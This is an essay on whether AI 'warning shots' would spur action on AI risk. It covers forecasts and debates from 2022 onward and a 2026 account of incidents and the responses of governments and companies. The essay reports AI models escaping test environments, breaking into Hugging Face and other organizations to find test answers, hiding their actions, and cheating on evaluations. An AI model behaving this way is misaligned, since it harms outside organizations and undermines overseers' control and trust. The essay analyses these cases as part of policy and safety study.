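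Their disagreement about whether a warning shot will happen may be partly about what counts as one. Lifland had come to think that an event needn't accurately represent the alignment community's fears to count, so long as it scared people and someone had a plan for using it.

Larsen and Lifland differ most on the last factor, which Larsen puts at 70 percent and Lifland at 5. Part of the gap arises because Larsen includes worlds in which researchers would have solved alignment anyway, while Lifland counts only worlds in which they would not have solved it without a warning shot. If researchers had a 50 percent chance of solving alignment without any warning, the extra resources would account for only 20 of Larsen's 70 points. The rest of the gap comes from different views of how hard alignment is, which Larsen said he was pretty uncertain about.

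Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed Larsen's 80 percent. Larsen had estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities and 30 on alignment, and expected a warning shot to make it shift most of its resources to alignment. Habryka didn't believe that 30 people there were working on keeping AI from killing everyone, and he offered to bet against the 80 percent. He acknowledged that nobody could collect winnings after the end of the world, but thought there were ways around this. He gave no number of his own. If we replace the 80 percent with 20, for example, Larsen's total falls to less than 1.4 percent.

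Neither man estimated how likely governments were to act competently, but NickGabs gave about a 20 percent chance that they would do something aimed at reducing existential risk from AI, and perhaps 5 to 10 percent that it would reduce the risk meaningfully. He thought Soares was probably right, but that 5 to 10 percent is a lot to someone who otherwise expects doom.

### Later forecasts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 in which 11 experts concerned about AI worked through their differences with 11 skeptics, mostly forecasters with excellent track records. The researchers defined a warning shot as an AI system causing more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. The median concerned participant gave a 17 percent chance of one by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 3 percent.

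The concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 32 percent if a warning shot happened and 22 percent if it didn't. The higher figure doesn't show that they expected the warning shot to do harm, because an AI that kills 10,000 people is evidence that AI is dangerous, and such evidence can raise a forecast even if the public reaction helps. Rosenberg and colleagues believed that most participants were taking this evidence into account.

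The group also considered "escalating warning shots", meaning one disaster followed within three years by a larger one. When participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of the risk was 37 percent if these events happened and 23 percent if they didn't. When they spent about an hour, it was 17 percent if the events happened and 23 percent if they didn't. So after more thought, the typical concerned expert seemed to expect a helpful reaction strong enough to outweigh the bad news. This is weak evidence because the group had only 11 people, but it's the opposite of what Soares would predict.

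Another project by the same institute pointed the other way. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) defined a warning shot in which AI systems deprive many people of basic freedoms, for example by keeping at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if this happened. When a reader questioned this result, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they may have expected this kind of incident to provoke a less useful reaction than mass deaths would.

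In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Fifty deaths is about a sixth of Bensinger's minimum, so the survey result is weak evidence against his 12 percent estimate. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which people could easily mistake for ordinary computer failures.

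### Recognizing a warning shot

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that people will recognize a warning shot. In his 2024 essay *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, he argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happened, or people would call the event a disaster. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is only promising to worry once something has convinced them to.

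Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The threats were funny because Sydney couldn't carry them out, and he thinks any early attempt by an AI to deceive or threaten people will look just as incompetent. People set Sydney's words to music, and Microsoft treated the behavior as a bug to patch. He compares these reactions with industrial accidents, where investigators regularly find a series of earlier faults that everyone had ignored because nothing bad followed.

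Gwern's definition covers only near misses, so his argument doesn't apply directly to an incident that kills thousands. But people can misunderstand a disaster too. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care machines decides to let patients die in many hospitals. One hospital might blame a power failure and another a faulty update, and much of the public could lose interest before investigators found the common cause. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the EA Forum, adds the worry that people may be less able to recognize a warning than they once were, because their sources of information have become much worse.

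Even if everyone agrees that AI was responsible, they may blame one company. Habryka predicted in 2022 that people would say "the problem was just that this company's CEO was evil" and deny that the incident showed anything general about AI. He was replying to Fabian Schimpf, who still had some hope that governments could act on a problem once they saw it. Explaining an incident well could make a large difference if Schimpf is right, but Soares expects governments to fail even after they understand the problem.

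But blaming one operator doesn't always prevent states from adopting general rules. In August 1986 Soviet officials blamed Chernobyl mostly on the plant's staff, and a month later states still adopted the two conventions on nuclear accidents. Those conventions required fairly little of anyone, whereas to halt AI development, governments would have to believe that every company's work is dangerous.

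### The 2025 version of Soares's view

Soares and Yudkowsky discuss recognition at length in the online supplement to their 2025 book. They recall that around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. By 2025, AI models had done both in tests, and the response was "more or less, a collective shrug". The incidents happened in the least worrying way possible, since the models tried to escape only some of the time, in contrived experiments, and may have been playing a role.

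They also expect any clear disaster to come from a fairly dumb AI, because a superintelligence wouldn't leave survivors to learn from it. People could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say they had to hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they might say a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

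Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning shot will help only if people have prepared for it. They write that if humanity does respond to a disaster by stopping the race to superintelligence, it will probably be because people were already starting to worry about superintelligence. They therefore advise against waiting for a clearer warning. They also say that a new invention or some social effect of AI might turn the public against AI without any disaster.

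This revises one part of the 2022 post, where Soares left it to optimists to explain why governments would respond better to the next shock. The supplement suggests a reason they might, which is that some officials might already have decided what they want to do, as with Iraq. Soares was no more optimistic about unprepared governments, and he and Yudkowsky still thought the reaction could be minimal or backfire disastrously. But by 2025 he was using the weakness of warning shots as a reason to start persuading governments immediately, rather than as a reason not to rely on them, as he had in 2022.

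## What AI incidents have changed since 2022

Legislators wrote most of the AI law now in force before anyone had reported an AI system doing serious damage on its own. Incidents have mattered more since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

### Laws that came without an accident

The nearest thing to a warning shot in 2023 was Sydney, the Bing chatbot persona that threatened users that February. Microsoft cut conversations to five exchanges, then loosened the limit over the following weeks. It's hard to name a government rule that resulted from the episode.

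In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. The speed of progress seems to have prompted the order more than anything that had gone wrong. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added to the president's worries. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

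The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models after seeing what those models could do. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, to take effect in January 2027. Both state laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Supporters of both state laws mainly cited what future models might do.

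So incidents caused very little of this regulation. Governments evidently will act on AI without a disaster, but their actions so far have been modest. A company can comply fully with SB 53 and still build whatever it likes. The European law goes further. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

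The most forceful American intervention wasn't a response to an accident either. From 12 June to 1 July 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the most advanced models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to The Star's *When AI goes rogue*, officials feared that the models were too good at exploiting software vulnerabilities. The restriction shows that the government can act within days to stop a company from distributing a model it considers dangerous. But the government was worried about who would use the models, and Anthropic remained free to develop better ones.

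### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, left a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test they were taking. They reached some internal datasets and credentials. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the impact as limited.

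Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that they were its own. Other companies then checked their records or answered questions from reporters. Ortutay, in *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*, lists what came out over the next two months:

| Made public | Developer | What its models did |
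|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into three organizations during tests |
| 5 August | Meta | Broke into one company during a test |
| 18 September | Google | Broke into three companies during a test in May |
| 24 September | OpenAI | Got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Used several US government websites in unexpected ways |

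None of these cases is known to have done lasting harm, but the companies weren't always forthcoming about them. Google confirmed its case only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, and Australia's prime minister, who announced the breach there himself, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The Hugging Face attack also turned out to be worse than OpenAI had first implied. By October, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) described a swarm of about 700 agents, many of which had tried to hide what they had done.

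*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, describes several earlier incidents that had done more damage and drawn much less attention. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. People directed both campaigns. In April 2026, however, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude Mythos models had broken out of a test environment by itself and posted on public web pages. The disclosure was deep in a 244-page document, and hardly anyone reacted.

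The essay suggests that the July incident drew a reaction partly because it made a good story and partly because the AI companies stressed that it mattered. A footnote adds that OpenAI's models had shown a more serious hacking ability than Anthropic's. If the essay is right about why people reacted, the size of the reaction doesn't depend much on the size of the harm, and companies have considerable control over which of their own failures become warning shots. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, says in the CNAS commentary that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders, so incidents confined to a company's own systems can remain secret.

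### What governments did about it

Governments reacted mostly by asking questions. On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes the later steps. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August. California's announced an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on 30 September, by which time he was investigating "incidents", plural. In Europe, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

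These inquiries rely on existing laws. The attorneys general thought OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, which were not written with escaping AI agents in mind. The Commission's enforcement powers began twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, on a date set years earlier. This suggests that an incident can matter even if it doesn't produce new law, because it gives officials a reason to use powers they already have. Those powers may be of limited use in this case. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the kind of testing in which the agents escaped.

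The White House relied on voluntary measures. An executive order in June, before the incident, had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models before their release. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported that the White House announced its framework for evaluating the most capable models in August but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). By then members of Congress were demanding urgent action. Dempsey's survey of the response in October includes lawsuits, bills, pledges and task forces. He warns that "a lot of this may be churn", though he thinks some of the activity on cybersecurity could be effective.

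The AI Incident Reporting Act, the bill that best fits the incident, would require companies to disclose significant AI risks and incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced it on 25 June, almost four weeks before OpenAI's announcement. In Kingdon's terms, the incident strengthened the case for an existing proposal. But the bill is a reporting rule, and Congress could pass it without slowing anyone's research.

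Talks between the United States and China went further than one might have expected in 2022. By mid-September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concerns about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' meeting in Washington. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two countries agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk and continued competition between the two countries.

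In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work, and that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the incidents of 2026 can't fully explain the idea.

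The incident channel resembles the conventions that states adopted after Chernobyl. It came even faster, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, but it isn't a treaty. Neither the channel nor the agreement on military AI limits what either country may develop.

### A resignation in September

The incident probably wasn't the main reason for the alarm around the September summit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 9 September. In a post on X that Gioino quotes, he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Public attention to AI risk surged within days, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that the chief executives of AI companies increased it further by calling for a slowdown.

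Researchers had resigned over safety before without much effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that by the time Coxon resigned, people had become more receptive to such warnings because of the Hugging Face incident and advances such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. On this account, the incident was one of several causes, and somebody inside a company still had to say publicly what the danger was. The incident's effect is hard to separate from that of rising capabilities, which would have frightened people anyway.

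Opinion within the industry was already changing. In July, The Star reports, over 1,300 people in the industry, including some at Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace" work on the most advanced AI. In 2022, a reader of Soares's post had mentioned a prediction market on whether some prominent event would cause mainstream AI capabilities researchers to take the risk more seriously by 2028, which stood at 7 percent. That now looks much too low, although anyone settling the bet would have to decide whether the researchers changed their minds because of a prominent event or because of their own models.

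### What companies did about it

OpenAI took the most visible steps. On 26 September, the day after it disclosed that its agents had used government websites, it announced a pause in training its most advanced models. Two days later it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Ortutay reports that the company wanted to weigh the model's gains in completing tasks against its unauthorized behavior. In 2022, Hubinger and Larsen had hoped for roughly this kind of warning, one that would make companies more careful without waiting for a law. But OpenAI didn't hold back for long, and the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

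Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

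The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The six-week delay would have so little effect presumably because smaller experiments continue at Anthropic and its competitors don't stop. A voluntary delay at one company is some evidence that its leaders are worried, but it provides almost none of the time that MIRI thought the world needed, which Bensinger had put at fifteen years.

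### Warning shot or security lapse

In a commentary published within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, CNAS called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot. It considered the attack a clear case of misalignment, because nobody had told the models to break into anything, and connected it to a wider pattern of cheating by AI models. The evaluation group METR had found that at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that every leading model it tested either cheated or tried to.

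Klonick (2026) disagreed two days later in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*. She argues that self-serving hype is leading regulators toward the wrong fixes, and that the real lesson isn't that AI went rogue. Other critics of the industry have also blamed lapses in the companies' security.

Some of the facts support the critics. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and it apparently failed to notice the break-in until Hugging Face described it publicly about a week later. Meta blamed its case on a misconfigured test environment that gave the model internet access. Irregular, an outside security firm, ran the tests in which the Anthropic, Meta and Google models attacked other companies, so those three cases are not independent evidence about AI.

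But a lapse in security explains only how the models could reach other people's computers, not why they attacked them. In OpenAI's case, the engineers believed the test environment was sealed, and the models went to considerable trouble to leave it in order to cheat. The two explanations can both be true, but they lead to different remedies. People who blame poor containment will want better test environments and penalties for negligence. If the problem is what the models try to do, better containment helps only until a model can defeat it.

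The attorneys general mostly took the first view, accusing OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental AI without reasonable controls. Habryka had predicted in 2022 that people would explain an incident by blaming one company, and for about a week they could. After Anthropic, Meta and Google made similar disclosures, it was harder to believe that OpenAI was uniquely careless.

CNAS's recommendations are fairly modest for a commentary about a warning shot. It wanted mandatory incident reporting, government oversight of models that companies use only internally, and clearer permission under antitrust law for companies to cooperate on alignment. It also wanted to raise the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, to several times its current level of about $10 million a year. Governments could adopt all of this and still fall short of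 what Soares meant by an adequate response, which is holding back the development of dangerous AI.

### Soares's verdict in 2026

Soares told a *New York Times* writer in August that the incident was possibly a "big moment" for the world, and called it "GPT's first felony". He also said "We're not there yet", meaning that AI agents had shown that they would grab useful resources but could not yet take over.

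Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (15 September 2026) that a slightly weaker version of his view had become mainstream among AI researchers, namely that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. The next day, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien complained in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that OpenAI had come only "kinda-sorta clean" at the end of July.

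By October, Soares said the incident gave him hope because it had publicly shown parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knew, causing lasting harm. Gioino also reports that Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning, and that Soares advised him to consider organizing his coworkers instead. "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice," Soares said. He had misjudged what would get the public's attention, though he and Yudkowsky had said in 2025 that public opinion might shift without a disaster. But he still thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left.

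No AI incident up to December 2026 has been the mass-casualty disaster that some strategies assume. The Hugging Face incident falls far short of what either Bensinger or Rosenberg and colleagues counted as a warning shot. People who want a pause in AI development are still making plans that depend on something worse. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, written in November, Jurkovic (2026) recommends lobbying Congress or the Trump administration for a pause only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face one happens within six months. Otherwise he would focus on persuading the companies directly or getting California to act. He thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028, and that in many cases where nobody has solved alignment by then, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or drastic slowdown within six to twelve months.
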